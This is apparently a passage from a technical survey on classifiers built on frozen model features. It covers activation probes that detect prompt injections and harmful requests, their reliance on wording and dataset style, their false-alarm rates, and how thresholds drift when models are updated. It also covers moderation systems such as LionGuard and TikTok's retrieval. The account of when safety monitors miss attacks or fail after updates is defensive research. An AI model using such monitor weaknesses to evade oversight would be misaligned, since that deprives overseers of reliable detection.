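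A better way to separate the two explanations is to keep the model fixed and change only the training examples. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, did this for prompt injections in six open models. On the usual test, position in the conversation and text length alone gave a ROC-AUC of 0.91 to 0.98. Standard probes flagged 41–80% of conversations without an injection and 92–98% of harmless texts formatted like an injection. When Kale and Vishwanath added examples of both to the training data, labelled as harmless, these rates fell to 4–27% and 3–16%.

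With the threshold set on normal traffic, the new probes caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the model, compared with 91% for the old ones, so the extra harmless examples had not simply made the probes less likely to flag anything. The activations must have contained a usable distinction that the probes had not learned from the earlier training set. These figures come from applications included in the probes' training data. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but detection varied with the model and the threshold. The new examples also improved a filter that uses only the text, so much of the problem was in the training data, whichever features the detector used.

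Fomin's results support the same reading for some datasets. When a dataset contains both malicious and harmless prompts, a classifier cannot label them all correctly just by recognising the dataset. Half the prompts were malicious in the collection of injections where accuracy fell to 69.1%, and including examples from that collection in training brought accuracy back to 94.5%. This is close to retraining a head on labelled data from the new distribution, and it suggests that the features held most of the information needed. Some of the recovery could still come from word patterns peculiar to that collection.

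Variety in the training data seems to matter as well. Wang and colleagues' probes on Llama-3.1-8B detected 15% or 42% of AdvBench requests, depending on which harmful dataset they were trained on. Fomin's probe on the same layer of the same model, trained on all the other datasets, detected 91%. That training set included HarmBench, though, and accuracy was much lower when both HarmBench and AdvBench were left out, which suggests that the 91% depended heavily on training requests similar to those in AdvBench.

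Better training data may also not be enough. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including reweighting the datasets and removing the directions that best identified them, and none closed the gap. Removing 16 such directions lowered average accuracy by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random ones made almost no difference, so some of the information that identifies a dataset evidently also helps to identify an attack. Deleting 14 features that looked like shortcuts changed ROC-AUC by only 0.1 points, so Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

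*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) examines a harder distinction, using 450 pairs of requests, each with one harmful and one harmless request on the same topic. Probes that separated broad collections well still blocked legitimate requests in these pairs or missed harmful ones. One difficulty was that scores could overlap across topics even when each harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner. For example, a harmful question about chemicals might score 0.9 and its harmless partner 0.7, while a harmful question about fraud scores 0.6 and its partner 0.4. The probe ranks both pairs correctly, but no single threshold classifies all four requests correctly.

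Pairs like these could also serve as training data, but they are hard to make without adding new clues to which request is harmful. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) describes a large set of paired requests whose makers counted the words on each side while making them. Even so, the pairs with "never" only in the harmful request outnumbered those with it only in the harmless request by 13,896. A correction pass reduced this difference to 7,377. A probe trained on such pairs could still get a little of its signal from single words.

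On balance, the probes in these studies rely heavily on wording and dataset style. The experiment with added harmless examples shows that a probe can do this even when the features distinguish harmful from harmless inputs, but that experiment covered only prompt injections. It is less clear how well a linear probe with ideal training data could detect plain harmful requests, especially those that differ from legitimate requests only in purpose.

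### False alarms and realistic rates of harm

A probe's false positive rate depends greatly on which harmless prompts it is tested on. The detector in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), which follows a prompt's activations through the layers, wrongly flagged fewer than 1.5% of prompts on average across seven ordinary benchmarks and none of the coding or maths prompts. The probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) gives examples of probes misclassifying talk about game strategy as harmful intent, and found that using more context reduced such errors.

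Real traffic lies between these extremes. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) comes closest to testing it. The researchers took 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, after removing those marked as toxic, and set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of them. The same thresholds flagged 2.0–3.6% of messages from a second public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. At 3.6%, reviewers would have more than three times as many false alarms as planned, solely because of a change in ordinary users.

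None of these experiments tests a probe on traffic with a realistic share of harmful requests. Such a test would need a very large sample. People would also have to label messages that existing filters had passed, not only flagged ones, or the test would leave out the requests that detectors tend to miss.

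## Experiments in which the feature extractor is replaced

The tests of harmful-request detectors in the previous section changed the requests and kept the language model fixed. In practice the model changes too, so a head trained on the old model's features receives different features for the same text.

TESSERA, an encoder for satellite data, describes each 10-metre square of land with 128 numbers. Yang and Feng (2026), in *Cross-Version Compatibility of TESSERA Embeddings Through Lightweight Translation*, trained a head on version 2 features to tell four types of land cover apart, and it was right on 93.7% of test points. On version 1.1 features for the same places, the same head was right on 6.1%, far below guessing. Both versions output 128 numbers, so the head ran without any warning.

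*A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) reports that each new version of the system's embeddings (feature vectors) forces other teams to retrain their models, and the migration often takes months or even quarters. Two papers from 2026 seem to reach opposite conclusions about when an old head is still safe to use for language models.

### Noise in place of an update

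Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, took 10,000 comments from Civil Comments, half of them toxic, and ran them through two Qwen language models. They scaled each embedding to length 1 and trained a logistic regression head. They then simulated an update, rather than testing a real one, by adding random noise to the test embeddings and scaling them back to length 1.

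Without noise, ROC-AUC was between 0.85 and 0.90. Noise of 0.01 or less did little harm, but at about 0.02 ROC-AUC fell to roughly 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The head's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors had confidence above 0.8. A team that monitored only average confidence could therefore miss the failure. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that retraining should be mandatory with every model update.

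They describe noise of 0.02 as a turn of about 1°, which would make the result alarming. But the formula in their appendix draws a separate random number for each coordinate, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and doesn't divide by the square root of the number of coordinates. With 896 coordinates,

length of the noise ≈ 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6

The embedding has length 1, and random noise in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to it, so

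angle of the turn ≈ arctan(0.6 / 1) ≈ 31°

A turn of 1° would need noise with a total length of about 0.02. The paper's signal-to-noise estimate puts the squared length of the noise at 896 × 0.0004 ≈ 0.36, so its length is about 0.6. By the same formula, the noise level of 0.01 that did little harm already corresponds to a turn of about 17°.

Even 31° doesn't easily explain a fall to chance. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve, noise would have to spread them roughly 20 times as widely to bring ROC-AUC from 0.85 to about 0.5. Scores that extreme would push average confidence close to 1, but it fell. Sahoo and colleagues also added one fixed vector to every embedding. This shifts every score from a linear head by the same amount, apart from a small effect of the rescaling. ROC-AUC should therefore hardly move, but they report a fall to near chance. The published formulas don't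 account for these results, so the code may differ from them.

Sahoo and colleagues caution that real updates may produce different changes, and they list the typical size of those changes in production as unknown.

### Probes moved to real successor models

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Marios Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two real successors of each. One was the developer's instruction-tuned chat model, and the other was a distilled model that DeepSeek had made by training the base model on reasoning text from its larger R1 model.

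Tsatsos took his training data from XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which the harmless ones contain the same alarming words as the harmful ones. He always tested on types of prompt that he had left out of training. He also measured how far each model's harm direction, which runs from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one, had turned. In the table, "old" is the ROC-AUC of the base model's probe on the successor, and "new" is that of a probe trained on the successor.

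| Base model | ROC-AUC on the base | Distilled: turn | old | new | Chat: turn | old | new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9° | 0.875 | 0.881 | 33.6° | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1° | 0.897 | 0.930 | 24.2° | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2° | 0.903 | 0.923 | 17.4° | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5° | 0.942 | 0.958 | 17.1° | 0.938 | 0.948 |

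The old probes lost at most 0.011 in ROC-AUC and sometimes gained. On OR-Bench, a separate collection of toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. How far a direction turned didn't predict the change in ROC-AUC. Distillation turned directions unrelated to harm, such as the one for whether a prompt starts with "How", by similar amounts. Some loss is still possible, since the confidence interval for one distilled model includes a loss of 0.045 and Tsatsos considers the intervals too narrow.

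Tsatsos's comparison in the table keeps model size fixed, and new probes separated the classes better on all four chat models than on their base models. Sahoo and colleagues also claim that instruction tuning makes toxic content about 20% harder to separate, but they compared a base model with 0.6 billion weights to a tuned one with 4 billion, so the models differed in size as well as training.

### Why the same angle can have different effects

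The two angles measure different things. In the noise experiment, 31° is how far each comment's vector turns, in a direction drawn separately for each one. Tsatsos's 17° to 35° is how far a single direction summarising all the prompts turns. A preliminary run allows a rough comparison. In that run, the average cosine similarity between each prompt's activations before and after distillation was 0.79 to 0.96, which corresponds to turns of about 16° to 38°. Individual vectors therefore seem to have moved about as far in the real updates as at the noise level where Sahoo and colleagues report collapse.

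Suppose a harmful message scores 2 and a harmless one scores 1. If an update adds 1 to both scores, the harmful message still ranks higher. If random noise lowers the harmful message's score by 0.8 and raises the harmless one's by 0.6, the order reverses. Real updates apply the same function to every text, so the scores of similar texts tend to change by similar amounts, whereas independent noise changes the scores of even near-identical texts by different amounts.

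A linear head also ignores any movement perpendicular to its weight vector w. If each class forms a round cloud of the same size and the harm direction turns away from w by an angle θ, then

separation kept by the old head = cos θ × separation available to a new head

For the distilled Llama model, the angle is 35.1°, which has a cosine of 0.82. A new probe has a ROC-AUC of 0.930, and keeping 82% of that separation would give about 0.886. The old probe scored 0.897, slightly above this estimate. Tsatsos found that the old probe beat the estimate for all four distilled models, perhaps because part of the rotation was in directions the probe ignores, though he treats this as exploratory.

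A pure rotation of the features is reversible, so a retrained linear head can match the old one. Independent noise destroys information about each text, so a retrained head can only learn to rely on the features the noise affects least.

A change that affects all texts in the same way can still make an old head fail. The successors here started from the base model's weights, which probably kept most features in roughly the same place. The TESSERA releases used different training methods, and a head fitted to one was useless on the other.

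### Keeping the ranking but losing the threshold

ROC-AUC depends only on the ranking, but a filter also needs a threshold. Tsatsos chose a threshold that caught 90% of harmful XSTest prompts on the base models. On OR-Bench it caught only 19–34% of toxic prompts, because those prompts got lower scores. At their default threshold, the base models' probes caught 59–81% of toxic prompts and flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions. They also flagged the 29–42% of harmless but alarming prompts already mentioned.

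Part of the signal the probes used was probably wording. A classifier given only the text had a ROC-AUC of 0.640 on OR-Bench, compared with 0.669 to 0.840 for the probes. The probes' lead over the text classifier was smaller than on XSTest.

Those thresholds failed because the data changed, as in the held-out-dataset tests. Changing the model can also make thresholds fail. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38–68% of the harmless but alarming prompts, though their ROC-AUC on OR-Bench had barely changed.

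In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model without changing the probe or threshold. The results at the two extremes of their 18 comparisons follow.

| Update | ROC-AUC | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to chat model | 0.917 to 0.911 | 1.01% to 15.12% | 39.6% to 79.1% |
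| Mistral-7B chat model, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.978 to 0.973 | down by about 95% | 73.8% to 36.5% |

ROC-AUC never changed by more than 0.006, but the false positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in one. Eight of the ten increases occurred in the nine comparisons that started from a base model and used text without chat formatting. The other nine comparisons mostly involved models already tuned for chat, but they also used a different prompt format, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

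The threshold matters most when harmful messages are rare, because the review queue then stays manageable only if the false positive rate is very low. If one message in 1,000 were harmful, the first update in the table would raise false alarms from about 1,000 to 15,100 per 100,000 messages. The second update would shorten the queue, which reviewers might welcome without knowing that the filter now missed most harmful messages.

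Strict thresholds are also the most sensitive to a shift in scores, because they sit far out in the tail of the harmless ones. Suppose harmless scores follow a bell curve and an update raises every score, harmful or not, by half a standard deviation. The ranking stays the same, but false positives multiply:

| False positive rate before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21.7% | about 2 times |
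| 1% | 3.4% | about 3 times |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | about 5 times |

Real updates behave roughly like this, but they also stretch the scores somewhat. In 63 tests, Shire and Kim tried to reproduce the new false positive rate by shifting and stretching the old harmless scores to match the new mean and spread. They came within a factor of 1.5 in about 90% of the tests, and in 73% when they only shifted the scores. In the 22 tests where the rate had clearly moved, they came that close in 77% with both adjustments and 41% with shifting alone.

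Resetting the threshold needs no new labels. The team runs stored harmless messages through the new model and sets the threshold at the score that 1% of them reach. Shire and Kim tried this in nine comparisons, and it brought the average false positive rate back to within 2% of its target. Recall depends on the new model, and for the Mistral update in the first row it was 35.1%, below the original 39.6%. The stored messages must resemble current traffic, or the new threshold will be wrong for that traffic.

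### Updates that damage the ranking too

A frozen classifier does not always rank examples as well after its feature extractor changes. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested frozen probes for four properties, including harmful requests and personal information, on two chat models. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, lowered ROC-AUC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of tests. Fine-tuning with LoRA lowered it by that much in 43%. Across all the updates, the typical probe for harmful requests lost 10 points of recall at a 1% false positive rate.

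The drop in performance varied widely between tasks. ROC-AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of tests of the personal-information probes, but in only 8% of tests of a probe that separated unsafe requests from safe ones resembling them. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the new features usually still contained the information, but the old probes no longer fit them.

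Duan may have found more damage than Tsatsos or Shire and Kim partly because the activations came from a different position in the text. Duan took them from the last token of the formatted prompt, just before the model's answer. Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of the plain prompt, and Shire and Kim averaged the whole prompt or user message. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that probes transferred between base models and their post-trained versions worked on the text itself, wherever this could be tested, but worked less well at the position where the answer forms. When Shire and Kim used the last position instead of averaging, one update that had barely changed ROC-AUC lowered it by 0.048. They also chose the layer again for that test, so the position may not be the only cause.

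### Refitting the head or converting the features

To refit a head, a team has to run its labelled examples through the new encoder. The wildlife agency would therefore need to keep its fifteen ocelot pictures and their labels, because it can't refit the head from the stored vectors. With those, it wouldn't need any new labelled pictures.

On XSTest, new probes beat the old ones by 0.006 to 0.033 on every successor. On OR-Bench, the difference ranged from a gain of 0.060 to a loss of 0.028, so a refitted head can be worse on unfamiliar data, at least with only 450 training prompts. A refitted head's scores are also on a new scale, so the team must choose the threshold again.

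A team that no longer has its labelled examples can instead convert the new features into the old format. *Drift-Adapter* (2025) does this for document search. It runs a sample of documents through both encoders and trains a small function g to minimise

average of ‖g(new vector) − old vector‖²

The old system then works on g's output. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* reports that a linear converter caused no loss in online tests.

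Yang and Feng's converter from version 1.1 to version 2 raised their head's accuracy from 6.1% to 91.7%, close to the original 93.7%. Macro-F1, which weights every class equally, stayed further below its original value (0.795 against 0.844), so the less common types of land cover may have lost more. One reason to expect this is that the formula for g averages over all examples, so an error in a detail that only a rare class depends on adds little to the total.

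Similar vectors don't guarantee correct predictions. At 20 new sites, a converter trained on the original sites produced vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.90 to the real ones, but the head's accuracy was only 59.7%. With a converter trained on other sites from the new group, the similarity was lower, at 0.88, but the head's accuracy was 78.4%. Yang and Feng advise fitting the converter near the places where it will be used and judging it by the head's predictions. They tested on only four of the new sites, and one land type made up two-thirds of the points.

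Converting features can also repair the ranking without fixing the threshold. In Duan's experiments, a converter fitted without labels repaired all 111 damaged probes, judged by a test based on ROC-AUC. Shire and Kim fitted two types of converter in 27 settings each and kept the old threshold. The false positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 settings with one type and in 13 with the other.

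## Evidence from content moderation built on text embeddings

*LionGuard* (Foo and Khoo, 2024) describes a harmful-content filter that GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, built from a frozen text encoder and a linear head. The filter is for Singlish, an English creole that borrows heavily from Chinese, Malay and Tamil. For example, "chionging" adds an English ending to a Chinese word for rushing. Several kinds of harm in the data have fewer than 200 positive examples.

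### A linear head for Singlish

Foo and Khoo started from 8.9 million comments posted between 2020 and 2023 on a Singapore forum known for abusive talk and on three Singapore sections of Reddit. Because few of the comments were harmful, Foo and Khoo took half of their 138,000 texts from threads about controversial topics or with offensive words, and drew the other half at random from the rest. Three language models (GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and PaLM 2) labelled each text for seven kinds of harm. The researchers used a label only when all three models agreed, which left 99,597 texts for the overall decision between safe and unsafe.

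The encoder is BGE Large, a general-purpose text-embedding model. The head is a ridge classifier, a linear head that treats the label y as +1 or −1 and minimises

Σ (w · z + b − y)² + α‖w‖²

The second term keeps the weights small. Foo and Khoo set α to 1 without tuning it and fitted a separate head for each kind of harm. The table compares the PR-AUC of these heads with that of a small neural network on the same features and that of OpenAI's Moderation API, a general service that scores text for harm. The second column is an estimate based on the test split holding 15% of the data.

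| Category | Positives in the data | Expected in the test split | Ridge head | Neural network | Moderation API |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe overall | 8,375 | 1,256 | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.675 |
| Toxic | 7,295 | 1,094 | 0.827 | 0.802 | no score |
| Sexual | 695 | 104 | 0.485 | 0.388 | 0.230 |
| Hate | 537 | 81 | 0.480 | 0.375 | 0.228 |
| Violence | 153 | 23 | 0.514 | 0.299 | 0.137 |
| Public harm | 147 | 22 | 0.491 | 0.319 | no score |
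| Harassment | 101 | 15 | 0.413 | 0.254 | 0.081 |
| Self-harm | 82 | 12 | 0.507 | 0.286 | 0.488 |

The ridge head beat the neural network in every category, narrowly where positives were plentiful and by a lot where they were scarce. This fits the results on ImageNet-LT, where heads with more layers did worse on rare classes.

Adapting the encoder to Singlish didn't help either. Foo and Khoo trained BGE Large to fill in missing words in 500,000 unlabelled local comments, and the ridge head's overall PR-AUC fell slightly, from 0.819 to 0.794.

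At the default threshold, LionGuard found 81% of unsafe texts with 63% precision. The Moderation API found 56% with 74% precision. About 8% of the texts were unsafe, so these figures imply false positive rates of roughly 4.4% and 1.8%. If one message in 1,000 were harmful, precision would be about 2% for LionGuard and 3% for the API. LionGuard would need a much stricter threshold for a live queue where harmful messages are that rare.

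### How far the comparisons can be trusted

With only 12 positives for self-harm, LionGuard's PR-AUC lead of 0.019 is too small to distinguish from chance. PR-AUC is roughly the average of the precision at each positive's rank, so a single text can contribute up to 1/12, or 0.083, to the score. Chance is a much less likely explanation for LionGuard's lead of 0.252 on hate, which has about 81 positives.

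The labelling also gives LionGuard an advantage. The same three language models labelled both the training and the test texts using the same definitions, while the Moderation API follows OpenAI's own definitions of harm. Foo and Khoo checked the labels by having three people label each of 11,997 texts. All three people agreed on whether a text was safe for only 52.9% of them. When the people were unanimous and the models were too, the people and the models agreed 94.1% of the time. For self-harm, they agreed on all 6,817 such texts, but at a rate of 0.06%, only about four of those would be positive.

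Foo and Khoo also conclude that a large general-purpose encoder works much better than specialised ones. HateBERT, a language model trained further on abusive Reddit comments, had an overall PR-AUC of 0.083 with the ridge head, about what random guessing would get. A model trained on abuse very likely carries some usable signal about it, so a poor way of combining HateBERT's token vectors into one could explain the result.

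Other scores in the comparison look odd as well:

- BGE Small, from the same family as BGE Large, scored 0.171. BERT Large, which has slightly more parameters than BGE Large, scored 0.183. Neither the type of training nor size alone explains the 0.819.
- Six of the weaker encoders, paired with a head made of decision trees, had PR-AUCs within 0.002 of each other in each of the seven categories. Different features would not normally give such similar results.
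- HateBERT scored 0.079 on self-harm, where guessing would get about 0.0006, and 0.076 on toxicity, where guessing would get 0.073.

The study is therefore good evidence that BGE Large works for Singlish, but weak evidence that specialised encoders don't. If the fault is in the scoring rather than the features, it could also affect LionGuard's category results.

A more complex head can sometimes improve results from frozen text features. In *Structuring Semantic Embeddings for Principle Evaluation*, Shen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested toxic-comment detection with about one toxic comment for every 25 harmless ones. They trained a small network to compress each frozen vector from 1,024 numbers to 64 while pulling comments with the same label together. Logistic regression had an F1 of 0.493 on toxic comments with the compressed vectors, compared with 0.396 with the originals. As with the contrastive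 adapters on CLIP, the information was already in the frozen vectors. But the training data had one toxic comment for every three harmless ones, and F1 depends on the threshold, so correcting for class frequency might have closed part of the gap without a new network.

Foo and Khoo also didn't test LionGuard's head on an unfamiliar kind of data. They kept each discussion thread within one split, which stops near-duplicates from inflating the score, but the training and test texts came from the same forums and the same years. Their results show that a developer can fit a local head to generic features, but not how well that head would handle new slang or text from a different website.

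### LionGuard 2 and new languages

*LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor, which GovTech runs on a platform for government services. The frozen encoder is now OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which turns each text into 3,072 numbers. The training set shrank to 26,207 texts, mostly forum comments, of which 13% are unsafe. The test comments come from a later period than the training comments.

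The head is now a small neural network with separate outputs for six kinds of harm and one for unsafe content overall. For the kinds that have two levels of severity, the network gives p₁, the probability of at least level 1, and p₂, the probability of level 2, with p₂ never larger than p₁. Retraining takes under two minutes on an ordinary processor.

In one experiment, changing the head's training data made a large difference even though the encoder stayed the same. A head trained on Singapore comments had an average F1 of 80.3%, one trained on public English datasets had 45.3%, and one trained on both had 81.5%. The frozen features evidently contained the information the task needed, but the head trained only on the public English datasets used it poorly. Those datasets may also have been smaller, since they supplied only 3,776 of the final texts.

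The training set included Chinese, Malay and Tamil only where Singlish speakers had mixed them into their comments, so tests in those languages involve a change of domain. Tan and colleagues used RabakBench, about 5,300 texts that the same four researchers introduced in *Lost in Localization* (2025). LionGuard 2 had an F1 of 88.1% on Singlish and 66.6% on Tamil. Its scores on Chinese and Malay were 87.8% and 78.4%, but two tables in the paper assign these scores to opposite languages. OpenAI's Moderation API scored between 64% and 70% on Singlish, Chinese and Malay, and 7.4% on Tamil.

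These results are encouraging for a head trained mainly on Singlish, but the test is fairly easy. The other language versions are translations, so the topics stay the same. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a collection of safety tests for Southeast Asian languages, notes that RabakBench's prompts come from online forums and mostly reflect conversation between people rather than requests to a chatbot. LionGuard's training comments also come from forums.

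Native speakers also wrote 391 new test cases, including harmless messages with alarming words. LionGuard 2's F1 was 85.0% in Chinese and 81.4% in Malay, the best of the six filters tested. In Tamil its accuracy was 40.7%, below the 66.7% it would have reached by flagging every case, since 72 of the 108 Tamil cases were unsafe.

It isn't clear whether the encoder or the head causes the poor performance on Tamil. All six encoders that Tan and colleagues tried did worst on Tamil, which suggests the problem is in the features. Adding machine-translated Malay and Tamil to the training data lowered the Tamil score further, from 66.5% to 23.1%, but many of those examples were bad because the translator often lost the toxic meaning. Training a head on several thousand genuine Tamil comments would settle the question.

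The choice of encoder also made a large difference elsewhere. With the same kind of head, the next-best encoder scored 67.9% on RabakBench's Chinese texts and 64.2% on its Singlish texts. The ranking was less clear on LionGuard 2's own test set, where Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a small open model, is listed at 87.2% and OpenAI's encoder at 77.0%. The listed scores for Qwen3 and one of Cohere's encoders are identical in all three of the other languages, so at least one row probably contains a copying error.

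Tan and colleagues also compared their design with lightweight fine-tuning of the much larger LlamaGuard-3-8B. In this early trial, the frozen encoder with a new head scored 82.9% on their test set, and the fine-tuned model scored 82.1%. On RabakBench's Singlish texts, the fine-tuned model scored higher, at 89.8% compared with 85.8%. Training the head took a minute on an ordinary processor, while fine-tuning the large model took 16 hours on a powerful graphics processor.

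LionGuard 2 was weaker on some serious harms than its overall scores suggest. On RabakBench, its F1 for hate was 72.6%, far above the Moderation API's 43.0%, but it trailed the API on violence (40.0% against 57.7%) and on the milder level of self-harm (58.9% against 61.4%). The self-harm gap was wider on BeaverTails, a general English collection, where LionGuard 2 scored 50.8% and the API 70.9%.

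The original LionGuard did badly on the new tests. An updated version had an F1 of 58.4% on RabakBench's Singlish texts, below the Moderation API's 64.0%. On LionGuard 2's test set, it scored 53.7% and the API 54.7%. On its own test set, the original had scored well above the API. This is some evidence that a head fitted to one collection performs less well on others, even within one country. But the definitions of harm had changed, OpenAI had upgraded its API, and F1 at a fixed threshold also falls when that threshold no longer suits the data.

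The new design also depends on OpenAI's encoder, so GovTech will have to retrain and retest the head if OpenAI changes the encoder.

### Searching live traffic for rare positives

LionGuard's developers found harmful texts by choosing threads likely to contain them. OpenAI searched for such texts with its own classifier. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe an early version of OpenAI's Moderation API in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. Among the user prompts they sampled, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats.

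Their method is a form of active learning, in which the current model helps to choose the examples that people label next. The model scores a large random sample of live traffic, and the developers then combine three selections:

- Random messages, which keep some of the data representative of normal traffic.
- Messages that score above a threshold, which are likely to be harmful.
- Messages that score close to 0.5, about which the model is most uncertain.

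Markov and colleagues compared active learning with purely random selection over three rounds. Each round, they scored 500,000 messages, had people label about 2,000 of them, and retrained the model. With active learning, 1.85% of the labelled messages were self-harm, compared with 0.09% under random selection. The share of hateful threats was 0.67%, compared with 0.03%. At these rates, collecting 100 examples of self-harm would take roughly 5,400 labels instead of 111,000.

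The resulting training data contain a far higher proportion of harmful messages than the traffic does, so the model's probabilities need the correction for class frequency. Active learning is also much better at collecting more examples of a known harm than at discovering a new one. A harmful message of an unfamiliar kind may score close to zero, and then only the random selection can find it, at the same low rate as before.

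Local data mattered as much here as in Singapore. A model trained on about 90,000 public examples had a PR-AUC of 0.063 for self-harm on OpenAI's traffic. Adding 69,000 artificial examples raised it to 0.086, and then adding 60,000 labelled messages from the traffic raised it to 0.621. If the validation set of about 5,500 messages was a random sample, only around five involved self-harm, which is too few for the exact self-harm scores to mean much. For hate, which is more common, the same steps raised PR-AUC from 0.417 to 0.551 and then to 0.843.

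OpenAI fine-tuned the whole network, so these gains don't show what a new head alone would have achieved. Training the encoder also let Markov and colleagues use 100,000 unlabelled messages to penalise features that made public examples easy to distinguish from live traffic, which can't be done with a frozen encoder. This raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281 when the only labels were public ones, but added almost nothing when the training set included labelled traffic.

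### Matching new videos to known examples

TikTok has a more urgent version of the problem. A harmful trend can spread before anyone has collected enough videos to train a classifier. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation*, describe a system that needs no trained head. Moderators or a clustering program pick a few example videos of the trend, called seeds, and the system scores each new video by its closest seed:

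score(x) = max over seeds s of cos(z_x, z_s)

If the score passes a threshold, the system can restrict the video or send it to a reviewer. The method resembles nearest-class-mean classification, but it compares a video with each seed separately, so it can detect a trend that takes several forms. Detecting a new trend requires new seeds and perhaps a new threshold, but no training.

In live use alongside the existing classifier, the system raised the number of moderation actions by 10.32% without a significant change in TikTok's other key measures. Liang and colleagues also checked three trends by hand:

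| Trend | Videos | Found by retrieval | Found by the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 141 | 97.9% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 120 | 95.8% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 225 | 100.0% | 0.9% |

They report that the system handles a new trend within a day, whereas updating a classifier takes five days on average, and that it costs over 80% less.

The comparison shows that a few examples of a trend are very useful, but not that retrieval is better than a head, because the retrieval system had seeds from each trend and the classifier had never seen any of them. In the offline tests, 5% of each trend's videos served as seeds, which is 10 videos for the smallest trends and 1,000 for the largest. PR-AUC was 0.350 for the classifier and 0.955 for retrieval. A linear head fitted to the same seeds and some harmless videos would be a fairer comparison, but Liang and colleagues didn't test one. The live recall figures also depend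 on reviewers having found every video in the trend, and videos that both systems missed may be missing from the totals. The live results include no precision figure, so they don't show whether the additional moderation actions were correct.

TikTok's encoder isn't general-purpose either. The company trained it on 430 million videos, 230 million of which had detailed labels, many of them for specific risks. The training moved the embeddings of videos with the same label closer together. Training on these labels matters more for retrieval than for a trained head, because cosine similarity counts every feature, whether or not it relates to harm, while a head can learn to ignore irrelevant features such as a video's background.

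On four moderation tasks, 69% to 89% of the 200 closest matches were correct with this encoder, compared with 9% to 56% for an encoder trained by CLIP's method and 65% to 82% for one trained by MoCo, a self-supervised method. Liang and colleagues say they trained all three encoders on the same videos, so the low CLIP scores don't directly measure how an off-the-shelf encoder would perform. The MoCo result suggests that training on the platform's own videos provided much of the benefit, even without risk labels.

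The wildlife agency could use its fifteen ocelot pictures as seeds for retrieval. This would work if CLIP embeds new ocelot pictures closer to the seeds than pictures of house cats. But if it embeds pictures from the same camera close together, the system might return pictures of any animal photographed at the same spot.

### Choosing examples for an update

Retrieval depends on somebody noticing a trend. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) try to detect gradual changes in toxic language and then choose examples for an update. Their system compares recent comments with older ones in five ways: the mix of characters and words, the amount of abuse aimed at identity groups, the model's uncertainty, how much content it predicts to be toxic, and how much toxic content it misses. A large enough change in any of these triggers an update.

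They tested it on Civil Comments, where group-balanced retraining had improved worst-group accuracy. They trained on earlier comments and tested on comments from 2017. The share of comments attacking an identity group had risen by 3.25 percentage points, which triggered an update. Monitoring only the overall text would not have detected this change, because the general text measure was 0.078, far below its trigger of 0.30.

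The update uses 800 labelled comments, with a target mix of 35% toxic comments that the model scores low, 25% low-scoring attacks on identity groups, 25% harmless comments that it scores high, and 15% comments that it is unsure about. The table compares this mix with 800 random comments balanced between toxic and harmless. The researchers also took a model trained on another collection and tested it on DynaHate, a set of hate speech written to fool classifiers.

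| Update | Civil Comments: toxic recall | macro-F1 | DynaHate: toxic recall | macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 0.815 | 71.1% | 0.533 |
| Random, balanced | 85.0% | 0.824 | 81.7% | 0.526 |
| Chosen mix | 87.8% | 0.823 | 85.2% | 0.534 |

The gain on DynaHate may come mostly from a new threshold. Xin and colleagues reset each updated model's threshold on new data, aiming for 85% recall, but they kept the old threshold for the model that wasn't updated and didn't test it with a new one. The chosen mix reached 85.2% recall with almost unchanged macro-F1, and lowering the threshold alone could produce the same result.

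The advantage over random examples is also doubtful, because the reported figures conflict. The share of all comments that are toxic and missed should equal

share of toxic comments × (1 − recall)

On DynaHate, the figures for no update and for the chosen mix both imply that 55% of the comments are toxic. At that rate, the random update's missed share of 7.87% means a recall of about 86%, not the reported 81.7%. The same calculation on Civil Comments gives 90% instead of the reported 85.0%. If the missed shares are right and the recall figures are wrong, updating on random examples gave higher recall than updating on the chosen mix on both datasets.

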